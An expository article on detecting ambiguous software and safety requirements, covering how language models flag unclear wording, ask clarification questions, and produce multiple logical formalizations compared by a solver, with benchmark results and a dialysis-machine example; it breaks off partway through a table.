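# Detecting Ambiguous Requirements with Clarification Questions and Multiple Formalizations

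## How an ambiguous requirement becomes a wrong formal specification

Detecting ambiguous requirements means finding sentences in a system's written requirements that have more than one plausible meaning, before anyone builds or verifies the system based on only one of them. A requirement is a sentence in ordinary language stating what a system must or must not do. Engineers who want mathematical certainty about a system translate its requirements into logical formulas, and software can then prove that a program obeys those formulas. A formula meant to have the same meaning as a requirement is called a formalization. Large language models can now produce formalizations automatically, which researchers call autoformalization.

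A requirement written in natural language may have several readings, but a formula has only one, so whoever translates the requirement picks a reading, often without noticing. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) describes how an ambiguous requirement becomes an "unambiguously wrong" formal one. Clients rarely catch the mistake because their experts often cannot read the formal language well enough to see it. The same thing happens when a language model does the translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports that a model tends to produce the reading most common in its training data, and that verification can then succeed on the wrong specification.

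### Formulas and solvers

The simplest formalizations join true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". These are propositional constraints. Arithmetic constraints add comparisons between numbers. Hall and Eiers, whose tool audits requirements for medical devices, give an example that uses both: if a bolus (a single extra dose of fluid) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate. As a formula, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", this becomes:

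(bolus_active ∧ volume > 400) → alarm_active

A solver is a program that decides whether any values make a formula true and, if so, returns an example. To prove that a program always obeys a formula, an engineer gives the solver the opposite claim, that the program can reach a situation where the formula is false. If no values make the opposite claim true, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the values the solver returns are a counterexample.

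Many requirements also concern order in time, which engineers express in temporal logic. Its operators include *always* (a condition holds at every moment from now on), *next* (it holds at the following step), *eventually* (it holds now or at some later moment) and *until* (one condition holds up to the moment when another does). The choice of operator can settle a question that the sentence left open. For example, *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a requirement for a car's automatic transmission that whenever the car exceeds 45 m/s, the engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". The formula uses *eventually*, so a single moment below 2,700 rpm in the time window satisfies it. An engineer who took "remain" literally would have used *always*.

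### A temperature range with three readings

A hemodialysis machine cleans the blood of patients with kidney failure by pumping it along one side of a membrane and a warmed dialyzing fluid along the other. *The Hemodialysis Machine Case Study* (Mashkoor, 2016) provides requirements for such a machine as a test case for formal methods, including a table that gives the fluid temperature range as 33 to 40°C. Hall and Eiers use a full-sentence version of this entry, shortened here to "the temperature must be within 33 to 40°C", to illustrate three readings that differ only at the ends of the range.

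| Reading | Formula | Permits 33°C | Permits 37°C | Permits 40°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Exclusive | 33 < T < 40 | no | yes | no |
| Half-open | 33 < T ≤ 40 | no | yes | yes |

Suppose that the clinicians who wrote the requirement meant the half-open reading, and that a language model wrote the inclusive formula. A programmer works from the formula, and the finished software accepts any temperature setting from 33 to 40, both ends included. To verify the software, an engineer asks the solver for a setting that the software accepts and the formula forbids:

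(33 ≤ T ≤ 40) ∧ not (33 ≤ T ≤ 40)

No value of T makes this true, so the proof succeeds, and the machine accepts a setting of 33°C that the clinicians wanted to rule out. The solver would have returned T = 33 if the second bracket had contained the half-open formula, but nobody ran that query. No error message appeared because every tool worked correctly on the input it had.

A dispute over one exact temperature may be harmless in practice, but the same sentence has a more serious ambiguity that the three formulas do not capture. Mashkoor lists the range among the parameters that staff enter before treatment, so it presumably limits the temperature setting, which is usually 37°C. Someone who sees only the sentence could think it limits the measured temperature of the fluid. A measured 40.5°C would then violate the requirement, even though Mashkoor's separate alarm requirement applies only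 above 41°C.

In other systems, an unnoticed choice of interpretation can be dangerous. Kamsties and colleagues cite an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey in which a tank's pumps must shut off if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies constantly, so the requirement could refer to its mean, median, root mean square or minimum over those four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. If the tank has large, rapid waves, every trough brings the minimum below 100 meters, so the pumps can keep running while the water is dangerously high.

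AI coding agents have made comparable mistakes in code that a prover checked. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) documents security software that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof tools. In the code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, one routine encoded two bits per coefficient, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted every proof obligation about run-time errors, and the tests for the smallest set passed. Only tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the fault. The standard may not have been ambiguous, but the case is evidence that a proof does not protect against a wrong reading, whatever its cause. *claimcheck* (2026), a benchmark for measuring whether formal specifications match the requirements behind them, is based on the same concern, that a proof of a narrower property than the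 one requested is worthless even though it passes every check.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

A requirement is ambiguous if it has two or more plausible readings that differ in what they permit. The temperature requirement is ambiguous because the three formulas differ on whether they permit 33°C and 40°C. Permitting many temperatures does not make it ambiguous, since all three formulas permit both 35°C and 38°C. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to instructions for writing code: two plausible interpretations make an instruction ambiguous only if they give different outputs for some input. An instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from a list is ambiguous by this test. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one program drops every repeated number and returns 1, 3, 5, while another keeps one copy of each and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

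A requirement is vague when it gives an imprecise bound or value. One of Mashkoor's requirements tells the software to stop the flow to and from the dialyzer, the machine's filter, if the rate of fluid removal exceeds "a safe upper limit". This has only one meaning, but it doesn't specify the limit as a number. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes a similar distinction. With an ambiguous term, the difficulty is selecting a meaning, while with a vague term, such as "tall", it is deciding whether the term applies to a particular case. In practice, the user resolves an ambiguity by choosing between readings and a vague limit by providing a number.

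An omission is a missing rule for a situation that can arise. Mashkoor requires the software to disconnect the dialyzer from the fluid and raise an alarm when the temperature exceeds 41°C, but that requirement includes no condition for reconnecting the dialyzer. Elsewhere, the same document describes a bypass mode in which the dialyzer stays separated until temperature and conductivity return to "acceptable limits". A model given only the alarm requirement lacks this description, and an engineer who finds it must still work out whether the acceptable temperature limit is 40°C or 41°C.

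Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, precisely distinguish omission from ambiguity in communication standards. They consider the set of next states that the standard allows when a device in state s receives a message m. If the set has one element, the case is well specified. If the set is empty, the case is a "gap" and requires a new rule. If the set has two or more elements, the case is a "fork" and requires either tightening an existing rule or making the choice explicit. In 5G mobile networks, they found a legal message with one outdated session identifier that ends a single session on one implementation and cuts the device's entire connection on another.

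Some papers count omissions as vagueness. Yang and colleagues include omitted details in general, and Fang and colleagues include a requirement that a signal "should decrease" without saying by how much. A published detection rate for vagueness may therefore cover omissions too.

Some requirements are general on purpose. The dialysis range lets staff choose a setting for each patient, and a tool that narrowed it to 37°C would damage the requirement. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish "indifferent" underspecification, where the speaker accepts any of several outcomes ("use any reasonable color scheme"), from "pragmatic" underspecification, where the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it ("professional styling"). A wrong guess fails the speaker only in the pragmatic case. Models have trouble telling the two apart. When Dang and colleagues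 gave frontier models whole standards without a structured procedure, a third of the findings wrongly reported freedom that the standard deliberately grants as a defect.

Human inspectors also have trouble telling intended from unintended ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues consider this difficult, if not impossible, while reading a requirements document, so their definition of ambiguity includes both. Only the people responsible for the requirement can decide whether to leave it ambiguous.

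### Three definitions of ambiguity

Researchers have tested requirements for ambiguity in at least three ways, by examining the text, by checking how readers interpret it, and by applying a procedure. The same requirement can pass one test and fail another.

A text-based definition calls a requirement ambiguous if its wording allows two parses or contains a word with two senses. Kamsties and colleagues give the example "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours", which could mean showing a forecast for the coming day or showing the current weather continuously for a day. Applying this definition requires no survey or logic, but it is far too broad. By one count they cite, the 500 most used words in English have 23 meanings each on average, so almost any sentence would qualify as ambiguous.

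One definition counts a requirement as ambiguous only if competent readers understand it differently. Requirements researchers developed this idea in the 2000s, starting with Chantree and colleagues in 2006, and called it "nocuous ambiguity". An ambiguity is nocuous (harmful) if readers interpret the text differently, and innocuous otherwise. Yang, de Roeck and colleagues measured this in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity* (2010) by asking people for their interpretation and computing the share who chose each one. They classed an ambiguity as nocuous if no interpretation's share exceeded a set threshold.

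For the phrase "security and privacy requirements", 12 of 17 computing professionals took "requirements" to go with both nouns, one took it to go with "privacy" alone, and four called the phrase ambiguous. The leading interpretation has 71% of the responses, so the phrase is innocuous at a threshold of 70% and nocuous at 80%. The threshold is a judgment about risk, and it should be higher for a safety-critical system's document than for a cookbook. Among 200 pronouns from requirements documents, more than 60% were nocuous at thresholds of 90% and above, but fewer than eight were nocuous at 40% and below.

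Hall and Eiers define a requirement as ambiguous if a model formalizes it several times and a solver finds that the formulas are not equivalent. This requires no panel of readers, and each disagreement comes with a concrete situation where the formulas differ, such as a temperature of exactly 33°C. The weakness is that the result depends on the model as well as the requirement.

When context makes one reading obvious, a requirement can be ambiguous under the text-based definition but not under the reader-based one. In "Supervisors may only modify tasks they supervise to the agents they supervise", "they" could grammatically refer to supervisors or to tasks, yet 12 of 13 judges in the 2010 study chose supervisors. Readers can also agree on a dangerous interpretation, as the engineers in the water-tank case did. Those engineers shared a background, and according to Kamsties and colleagues,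 the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering would have been the root mean square. A survey's result therefore depends on who takes part.

The procedure can miss an ambiguity in a requirement that people read differently, because a model that strongly favors one reading by default may write the same formula every time. It can also flag a clear requirement as ambiguous, because a translation error, such as a missing pair of parentheses, can make two formulas differ. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of machine-written specifications in the proof language Lean, lists this error among its types of defect. The audit also found specifications that passed an equivalence check but were still unfaithful to the task description. Some of those defects were found only later, when Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove programs correct against the specifications.

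The text does not say whether the temperature range includes its endpoints, so a model may produce some formulas that include them and others that do not. Engineers who know the whole document might still agree that the range includes its lower endpoint, since Mashkoor's low-temperature alarm applies only when the temperature "falls below" 33°C.

### The order of work

There are two main ways to catch an ambiguous requirement before a wrong formula reaches the verifier. A language model can flag unclear wording and ask the user about it, or it can write several formalizations of the same requirement, where a logical difference between them is a warning that the requirement may be ambiguous. A practitioner can combine the two methods in five steps: flag, compare, ask, decide, and check.

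Flagging ambiguous requirements comes first because it needs only the text. Comparing formalizations can then reveal differences in meaning that seemed harmless in the wording, even in requirements the model did not flag. When two formulas disagree, the system asks the user about a case where they give different results, such as whether the machine may accept a setting of exactly 33°C, and the answer determines which reading to use. If nobody answers, someone must choose a formula on other grounds, or the system must abstain and report that it cannot settle the meaning. The last step is to check the chosen formula against what the user meant, because a model can mistranslate even a clear answer.

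## Having a model flag unclear requirements and question the user

The simplest way to look for ambiguous requirements is to give them to a language model and ask. This takes no formulas and no solver, so an engineer can check a whole document before formalizing any of it. The procedure for each requirement is:

1. Give the model the requirement, a definition of ambiguity and any related documents.
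2. Ask whether the requirement has more than one plausible reading.
3. If the model answers yes, have it quote the unclear words and write out the readings.
4. Send the user a clarification question, add the answer to the requirement, and run the check again.
5. When the model has nothing more to ask, go on to the formalization.

The model must name the ambiguous words and their possible meanings, because saying only that a requirement is ambiguous gives the user no question to answer. For the dialysis temperature range, a good reply would quote the word "within" and ask whether the range includes its endpoints. A better one would also ask whether the range limits the temperature setting or the measured temperature. The check has to run again after each answer because the requirement may still contain other ambiguities.

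### Ways to set up the check

The easiest method is to ask the model only whether a requirement is ambiguous and why. With this plain prompt, the model applies its own standard of ambiguity, which may be much stricter or looser than the engineer's.

A list of ambiguity types makes explicit what counts as unclear. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes nine warning signs given to human inspectors, including pronouns with an unclear referent, weak verbs such as "may", and contradictory numbers. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten types of ambiguity in programming tasks, including missing units, unstated rules for breaking ties, and ranges that may or may not include their endpoints. An engineer could paste either list into a prompt, but many phrases that match a warning sign are harmless. For example,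 the inspectors' list includes negative phrases, so it flags "The snake must not collide with any side of the board", a video game rule that few people would misread.

Examples in the prompt can also show a model what counts as ambiguous. Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues tested this on three sets of industrial requirements in *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs* (2025). Ten relevant examples improved the models' classification of ambiguous requirements by 20.2% on average, compared with no examples. Eight industry experts rated the models' output for naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance, giving it an average of 3.84 out of 5. An engineer can't tell from the average gain how many flags were correct, but adding examples takes little work for a company that has already labeled some of its own requirements.

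Another option is to train a dedicated detector. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jafari and colleagues in which specialized models beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at working out what an unclear pronoun refers to. The detectors in ClarifySTL, the temporal-logic tool by Fang and colleagues, also beat general models, exceeding 90% in both precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of ambiguous requirements flagged). But someone must first label many requirements, and the detector may miss kinds of ambiguity that the labels don't cover.

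Finally, the engineer can skip the separate check and let the model decide at each turn whether to ask a question or produce the result. Chat assistants and coding agents usually work this way. This is convenient, but when the model doesn't ask, the engineer can't tell whether it judged the requirement clear or overlooked an ambiguity.

### Searching the documents before asking

A model that sees one sentence at a time will ask questions that the rest of the document answers. Giving it background material can help. In *Context-aware large language models for ambiguity detection in requirements*, Poulsen, Guertler and colleagues (2026) added defects to requirements for NASA's James Webb Space Telescope and found that domain knowledge helped models tell truly ambiguous requirements from acceptable ones.

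*A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for "pragmatic ambiguity", where readers interpret a sentence differently because they have different background knowledge. One example is a requirement for "real-time analytics" on server performance. A system administrator might expect an update every minute, a software engineer every millisecond, and a manager every hour or day.

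In their system, a model first lists the ambiguous terms in a requirement and writes a question about each. The prompt tells it to ignore product names and technical standards, and includes an example of a clear requirement for which the correct output is an empty list. The system then searches the requirements document for passages that answer the questions. If it finds an answer to every question, it treats the requirement as clear.

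Otherwise, the system searches three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for the knowledge of a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one document, the novice collection had 99 articles that matched its keywords, and the expert collection had 31,774, drawn from related categories and subcategories. If the system can find three passages that are similar enough, one from each collection, it assumes that the three readers would agree. If it can't, it flags the requirement.

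Nair and Anish had experts label 288 requirements from two American road transport projects, and the experts marked 76 (26%) as ambiguous. Nair and Anish used 60% of these requirements to set the similarity threshold and tested the system on the other 40%. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, had a recall of 0.75 on one document and 0.76 on the other. These figures average recall for ambiguous and clear requirements, so the system did not necessarily catch three quarters of the ambiguous ones. A rough calculation from the accuracy and recall figures suggests that a little over half of the system's flags were correct on one document and about 60% on the other. The experts had also seen GPT-4's interpretations of the requirements before labeling them, which may have influenced their labels. Without a comparison to a plain prompt, it is unclear how much the system's extra steps helped.

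Searching the requirements document seems the part most worth copying. For the dialysis machine, a search could find the low-temperature alarm requirement, whose wording suggests that 33°C itself is acceptable. The engineer could then ask the clinicians to confirm this reading instead of asking an open question. The Wikipedia collections are more doubtful, because reading more articles isn't enough to gain expertise, and irrelevant articles can mislead the model. For example, when the system rewrote a requirement that traffic software calculate "measures of effectiveness", it inserted measures of daylight in lux.

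### How well models notice ambiguity

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called Orchid to measure how well models recognize ambiguity. They started with 1,304 descriptions of short Python programs from existing benchmarks. Agents based on the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each description four times to introduce a word with two meanings, an ambiguous sentence structure, an ambiguous phrase, or a missing detail. This produced 5,216 ambiguous descriptions. Experts spent over 246 hours individually checking and revising 1,312 of them.

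Five models were then given the original and rewritten descriptions and asked whether there was any ambiguity and, if so, to explain it. The table shows the results for words with two meanings in the HumanEval+ benchmark's 164 tasks. The third column is calculated from the published precision and recall, which is possible because the test pairs each ambiguous description with one clear original.

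| Model | Ambiguous descriptions flagged (recall) | Clear descriptions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 88% | 82% | 52% |
| CodeLlama | 39% | 29% | 57% |

Half the descriptions were ambiguous, so random guessing would have a precision of 50%, and these models did little better. Claude 3.5 flagged almost every description, so it caught almost all the ambiguous ones.

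These figures may understate what models can do. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones are now available. Yang and colleagues also removed input and output examples from the original descriptions before rewriting them, so some of the "clear" descriptions may have had real gaps that justified some of the false alarms.

Even when the models correctly flagged a description as ambiguous, they often failed to locate the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the responses into four levels: no ambiguity noticed, ambiguity noticed but not located, ambiguity located, and ambiguity located with plausible interpretations or options for the user. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 96% of a sample of 50 responses. On 164 tasks with ambiguous sentence structures from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, Claude 3.5 noticed an ambiguity 98% of the time. But it didn't locate the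 ambiguity in 73% of all cases, and it offered interpretations or options in only 17%. It did much better on ambiguous phrases, offering interpretations or options in 61% of cases.

Flagging a requirement as ambiguous is of little use for writing a clarification question unless the model also identifies the ambiguous part, because otherwise an engineer still has to find it. One task asks for a program that shifts the digits of a number "in a direction" but doesn't specify left or right. GPT-4 identified the ambiguous phrase and didn't offer the two directions as options, but the phrase was enough for an engineer to write the question.

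Shefa and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern, with models missing many problems and raising fewer false alarms. They compared ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, from five generations of each family, with expert judgments of requirements for engineered systems. On a set of 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station, the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems that experts had identified, and wrongly flagged 11%, over 100 runs. These figures cover every kind of quality problem, including unnecessary and incorrect requirements, which the models almost always missed, so recall for ambiguity alone could be higher. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones.

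The two studies used different models, prompts and material, so it's hard to know what caused the difference. An engineer can't assume that a model errs in a particular direction and should measure both kinds of error on the project's own requirements.

### Why precision depends on how many requirements are ambiguous

Even a good detector can raise many false alarms if most requirements are clear. Suppose 100 of a document's 1,000 requirements are ambiguous. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the ambiguous ones. If its false-alarm rate is 8%, it also flags 72 of the 900 clear ones. The engineer gets 162 flags, of which only 56% are correct.

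The table shows how the same detector would perform on other documents with 1,000 requirements. In the second row, 26% of the requirements are ambiguous, the same share that experts found in Nair and Anish's two documents.

| Ambiguous requirements | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 40 | 92% |
| 264 | 238 | 59 | 80% |
| 100 | 90 | 72 | 56% |
| 20 | 18 | 78 | 19% |

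Researchers often test detectors on sets where about half the items have a defect, as in the first row. Orchid's comparisons pair each ambiguous description with a clear one. Broccia and colleagues' test documents have defects in 40 of 79 requirements. If a detector has 92% precision on such a set, almost half its flags would be wrong on a document where only a tenth of the requirements are ambiguous.

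Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix of clear and ambiguous requirements, so an engineer can use them to estimate precision for a new document. At GPT-4's rates from the Orchid table, the document with 100 ambiguous requirements would get 79 correct flags and 576 false alarms, a precision of 12%. If the 47% recall and 11% false-alarm rate in Shefa and colleagues' study applied to ambiguity, the document would get 47 correct flags and 99 false alarms, a precision of 32%. For nine in ten flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%.

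These estimates assume that the rates stay the same on new material, which they may not. It is safer to label a random sample of the project's own requirements and run the detector on it. A sample of 100 requirements, ten of them ambiguous, gives a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate but only a rough one of recall, because each missed requirement lowers recall by ten percentage points.

Low precision was a problem before large language models too. *Using NLP tools to detect ambiguities in system requirements* (Bajceta, Leon Ortiz and colleagues, 2022) compared older tools on requirements from the train manufacturer Alstom. Two tools reached recalls of 0.85 and 0.98, but the highest precision of any tool was 0.68.

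### Whether models ask when they are free to answer

A model that flags too many ambiguities when asked to look for them may still ask too few questions when completing a task. HumanEvalComm, an early benchmark by Wu and Fard (2024), tests whether models ask questions when the description of a programming task is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, report that code models went ahead without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. HumanEvalComm doesn't mark the specific ambiguity in each task, so it is hard to judge whether a model asked about the right thing.

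*ClarifyCodeBench* adds those marks. Two PhD students took 419 programming problems and deleted one to three pieces of necessary information from each. For each deletion, they wrote a question that would recover the information and took the answer from the deleted text. The model receives the shortened problem and must either ask one question or return the finished program. After each answer, it chooses again, for up to six rounds. Hidden tests then check the program against the original problem.

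The problems needed 1.65 questions on average. Most models asked fewer.

| Model | Questions per problem | Solved after a chance to ask | Solved with the full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
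| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

The models scored higher when they could ask questions than when they wrote code directly from the shortened description. Giving them the students' questions and answers helped more, and brought their scores close to those with the full description. This suggests that the models could use the missing information well enough but often failed to ask for it. Reasoning before answering didn't fix this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with reasoning than without it.

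Gemini asked the most questions, but many of them weren't about the deleted information. When a problem had one deletion, the best model asked the right question 30% of the time. With two deletions, the best model asked both right questions only 8% of the time, and with three, the rate was close to zero for every model.

How often the models asked also depended on the kind of information missing. Without reasoning, three of the five models always asked about missing numerical precision, and the same three asked about missing units two thirds of the time. No model asked about missing comparison rules, such as how to break ties, more than 12.5% of the time, and three never asked about the order of operations. These fractions suggest that some categories contained only a few cases, so small differences between categories mean little.

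Some of the deletions may not have created an ambiguity. In one problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, and each of at most 100 operations either adds a card or removes one. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack is never empty when a card must be removed. But 100 operations can't remove more than 100 cards, so the remaining text still implies the guarantee. The model didn't ask a question and wrote a program that started with an empty stack, contradicting the first sentence of the problem. *ClarifyCodeBench* presents this as a failure to clarify, but it looks more like an ordinary programming mistake. If other problems are similar, the low number of questions is partly due to tasks that needed no clarification.

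Every problem in the benchmark has at least one deletion, so it doesn't measure how often models ask needless questions about complete descriptions. A model that always asked one question before starting might score well on the benchmark but annoy users in practice.

### Building whole programs from a short request

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2026) tested newer models on larger projects. Its benchmark has 341 tasks: 140 games, 100 small applications and 101 websites. The model sees only a short request, averaging 13 tokens (roughly ten words). Each task also has a hidden document, which lists 193 requirements on average. The model can question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds, and can stop at any point before that. It then writes its own requirements document.

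A second model compares this document with the hidden one. Each hidden requirement scores 1 if the new document covers it, 0 if it is missing, and −1 if it is contradicted. The document score is the average of these scores. The table also gives the share of questions that clarified at least one hidden requirement.

| Model | Useful questions | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 0.727 |
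| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27% | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 0.282 |

Asking questions helped every model, and the average document score rose from 0.212 when models wrote straight from the short request to 0.494 after questioning. But the model with the lowest share of useful questions wrote the best documents. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model must also understand and combine the answers. Persistence may be another reason, because a model that stops early can avoid many useless questions and still miss most of what it needs. With users who gave vague answers, GPT-5.6 Sol typically continued for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini stopped after two or three.

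Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, two coding agents that give a model tools and instructions for software work. A higher share of the questions were useful when the models ran inside the agents than when they ran on their own, but the documents were worse. When users gave detailed answers, the document score fell by 15.2% for Claude and 24.0% for GPT. The researchers suggest using the model on its own to write the requirements and the agent to write the code.

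The experiment tested whether better documents lead to better software. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol built each project from three starting points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote both kinds of document. The scores come from the original benchmarks, which measure how the finished software behaves.

| Project | Short request only | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
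| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Part of the improvement came from simply writing a document. Writing it added more than the questions did for games (0.261 versus 0.145), but less for small applications and websites. An engineer who can't reach the user may still benefit from having the model write out its assumptions before it starts. Someone can also review the document later and find a wrong assumption.

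### The simulated user

Both benchmarks use a language model in place of a human user. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, GPT-4o compares each question with the students' questions. If it matches one, the model under test receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it is told there is no ambiguity on that point. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the hidden document and answers as the user.

This makes it possible to run thousands of conversations under the same conditions. It is a reasonable test of whether a model asks questions, whether they concern the missing information, and whether the model uses the answers, but it is poor evidence of whether real people could answer the questions.

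The simulated user has a complete specification before the conversation starts, which real users often lack. The clinicians who wrote the dialysis range may never have considered whether a setting of exactly 33°C should be possible, and two of them might give different answers. They might also misunderstand a question about endpoints, or agree to whatever the model suggests. The simulated user does none of this, so the benchmarks probably overstate how much a question would help in such cases.

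The bias can also go the other way. A model in *ClarifyCodeBench* might ask a sensible question that the students didn't anticipate. The reply that there is no ambiguity could then make it less likely to ask more questions, whereas a real user might have given a helpful answer.

To make their users less ideal, Chen and colleagues based three user types on real conversations between developers and coding agents. One gives precise answers, one stays vague, and one changes the requirements along the way. These types account for about 80% of the users in the source data. The average document score was 0.609 with the precise user, 0.433 with the vague one and 0.439 with the one who changed the requirements. Any single figure for the benefit of asking questions therefore depends heavily on which type of user answers them.

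As a check, two people read 180 of the simulated conversations and identified the intended character 95.8% of the time. This confirms that the three characters differ from each other, but testing whether they behave like real developers would require comparing their answers with those of people who have the same project in mind.

The hidden documents may also inflate the results for finished software. A language model reconstructed them from material in the original benchmarks, which could include reference code, test cases and grading criteria, so a simulated user who answers from them may reveal what the graders will look for. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the user and had the best document score. It may interpret answers in its own phrasing more easily, although it also wrote the best documents when it asked no questions.

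Evidence from real people is scarcer. In Broccia and colleagues' experiment, 34 computer engineering students looked for defects in the requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. They found defects less accurately with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had no significant effect on how well they judged which defects were harmful or on how long they took. Students generally improved the second time, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less. The participants were beginners using GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in open conversation, so experienced engineers with a newer model and a fixed procedure might do better. Still, the result is a reason to test people and models together, because a model that can find defects by itself won't necessarily help a person find them.

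### What carries over from code to formal specifications

The coding benchmarks mostly measure how models deal with omissions. *ClarifyCodeBench* creates its problems by deleting text, and Chen and colleagues reduce a long document to about ten words, so in both cases the user supplies information missing from the request. By contrast, an ambiguous requirement such as the dialysis range looks complete, and a model can formalize it without noticing that anything is missing. The gains from asking questions in these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about how often a model would notice such an ambiguity.

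Models must ask about some of the same details in both settings. Whether a range includes its endpoints, which unit a number has and which event comes first can all change a formula. The order of events is especially important in temporal logic, and models in *ClarifyCodeBench* rarely asked about it. Other details, such as whether a program prints each answer on its own line, usually don't matter to a formal specification. A prompt based on a list of coding ambiguities should leave those out, or the user will have to answer questions that can't affect the formula.

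Mistakes are also easier to notice in code. A user who asked for a game can play it and complain that the controls are wrong, even if the model never asked about them. The clinicians can't try out a formula like that, and a proof won't reveal a mistake in it. Asking before formalization may be more useful than the coding results suggest, but only for ambiguities that the model detects. To catch the rest, the engineer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model flagging the requirement as unclear.

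## Generating several formalizations and testing whether they are equivalent

A model may interpret an ambiguous requirement differently from one attempt to the next, even if it never detects the ambiguity. An engineer can therefore look for ambiguities by having the model formalize the same requirement several times and using a solver to check whether the formulas are equivalent. Hall and Eiers's tool, VERIMED, uses this method.

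### The procedure

For each requirement:

1. Write a fixed list of variables, with a type and description for each, and a set of background constraints, C, that hold whatever the requirement means.
2. Have the model formalize the requirement N times in separate calls, using only the variables on the list.
3. Discard any formula that the solver can't parse or that uses other variables, or have the model repair it.
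4. For each pair of formulas A and B, ask the solver whether any values satisfy "C and A and not B", and whether any satisfy "C and B and not A".
5. If neither query has a solution, put A and B in the same group. Otherwise, keep the values that the solver returns.
6. Flag the requirement if there is more than one group.

The values from step 5 are a witness, a concrete situation that one formula permits and another forbids.

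The variable list is necessary because a solver can only compare formulas that use the same variable names. If one formula used T for the temperature and another used fluid_temp, the solver would treat them as unrelated quantities and report that two identical ranges differ. Hall and Eiers use a list of 85 variables for the dialysis machine, some true-or-false and some numerical, and include it in every prompt.

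The background constraints C stop the solver from returning impossible situations. One dialysis requirement sets a limit on air bubbles for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min". One formula might write this condition as 0 ≤ flow ≤ 200 and another as flow ≤ 200. They differ only for negative flows, so they belong in the same group if C includes flow ≥ 0. But C must not settle anything the requirement leaves open. If C limited the temperature to values strictly between 33 and 40°C, all three readings of the temperature range would be equivalent.

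Generating each formula in a separate call keeps the model from seeing its earlier formulas, which it might otherwise repeat. When a formula is malformed, Hall and Eiers send the solver's error message back to the model and allow up to five retries. If some formulas still fail, the engineer should record how many valid ones remain, because agreement between two is much weaker evidence than agreement among five.

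Step 4 needs both queries because one formula may be stricter than the other. The inclusive temperature range permits everything that the exclusive range does, so "exclusive and not inclusive" has no solution, and only "inclusive and not exclusive" reveals the difference.

In principle, a solver can always answer these queries for formulas that combine true-or-false variables with linear arithmetic. With more complex formulas, such as statements about every item in a list of any length, it may run out of time or return "unknown". The engineer should then report the pair as undecided, not as equivalent.

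### Five samples of the temperature range

Suppose a model formalizes "the temperature must be within 33 to 40°C" five times. Two formulas are inclusive (33 ≤ T ≤ 40), two are exclusive (33 < T < 40), and one is half-open (33 < T ≤ 40). The solver finds these differences:

| Readings compared | Temperatures where they differ |
|---|---|
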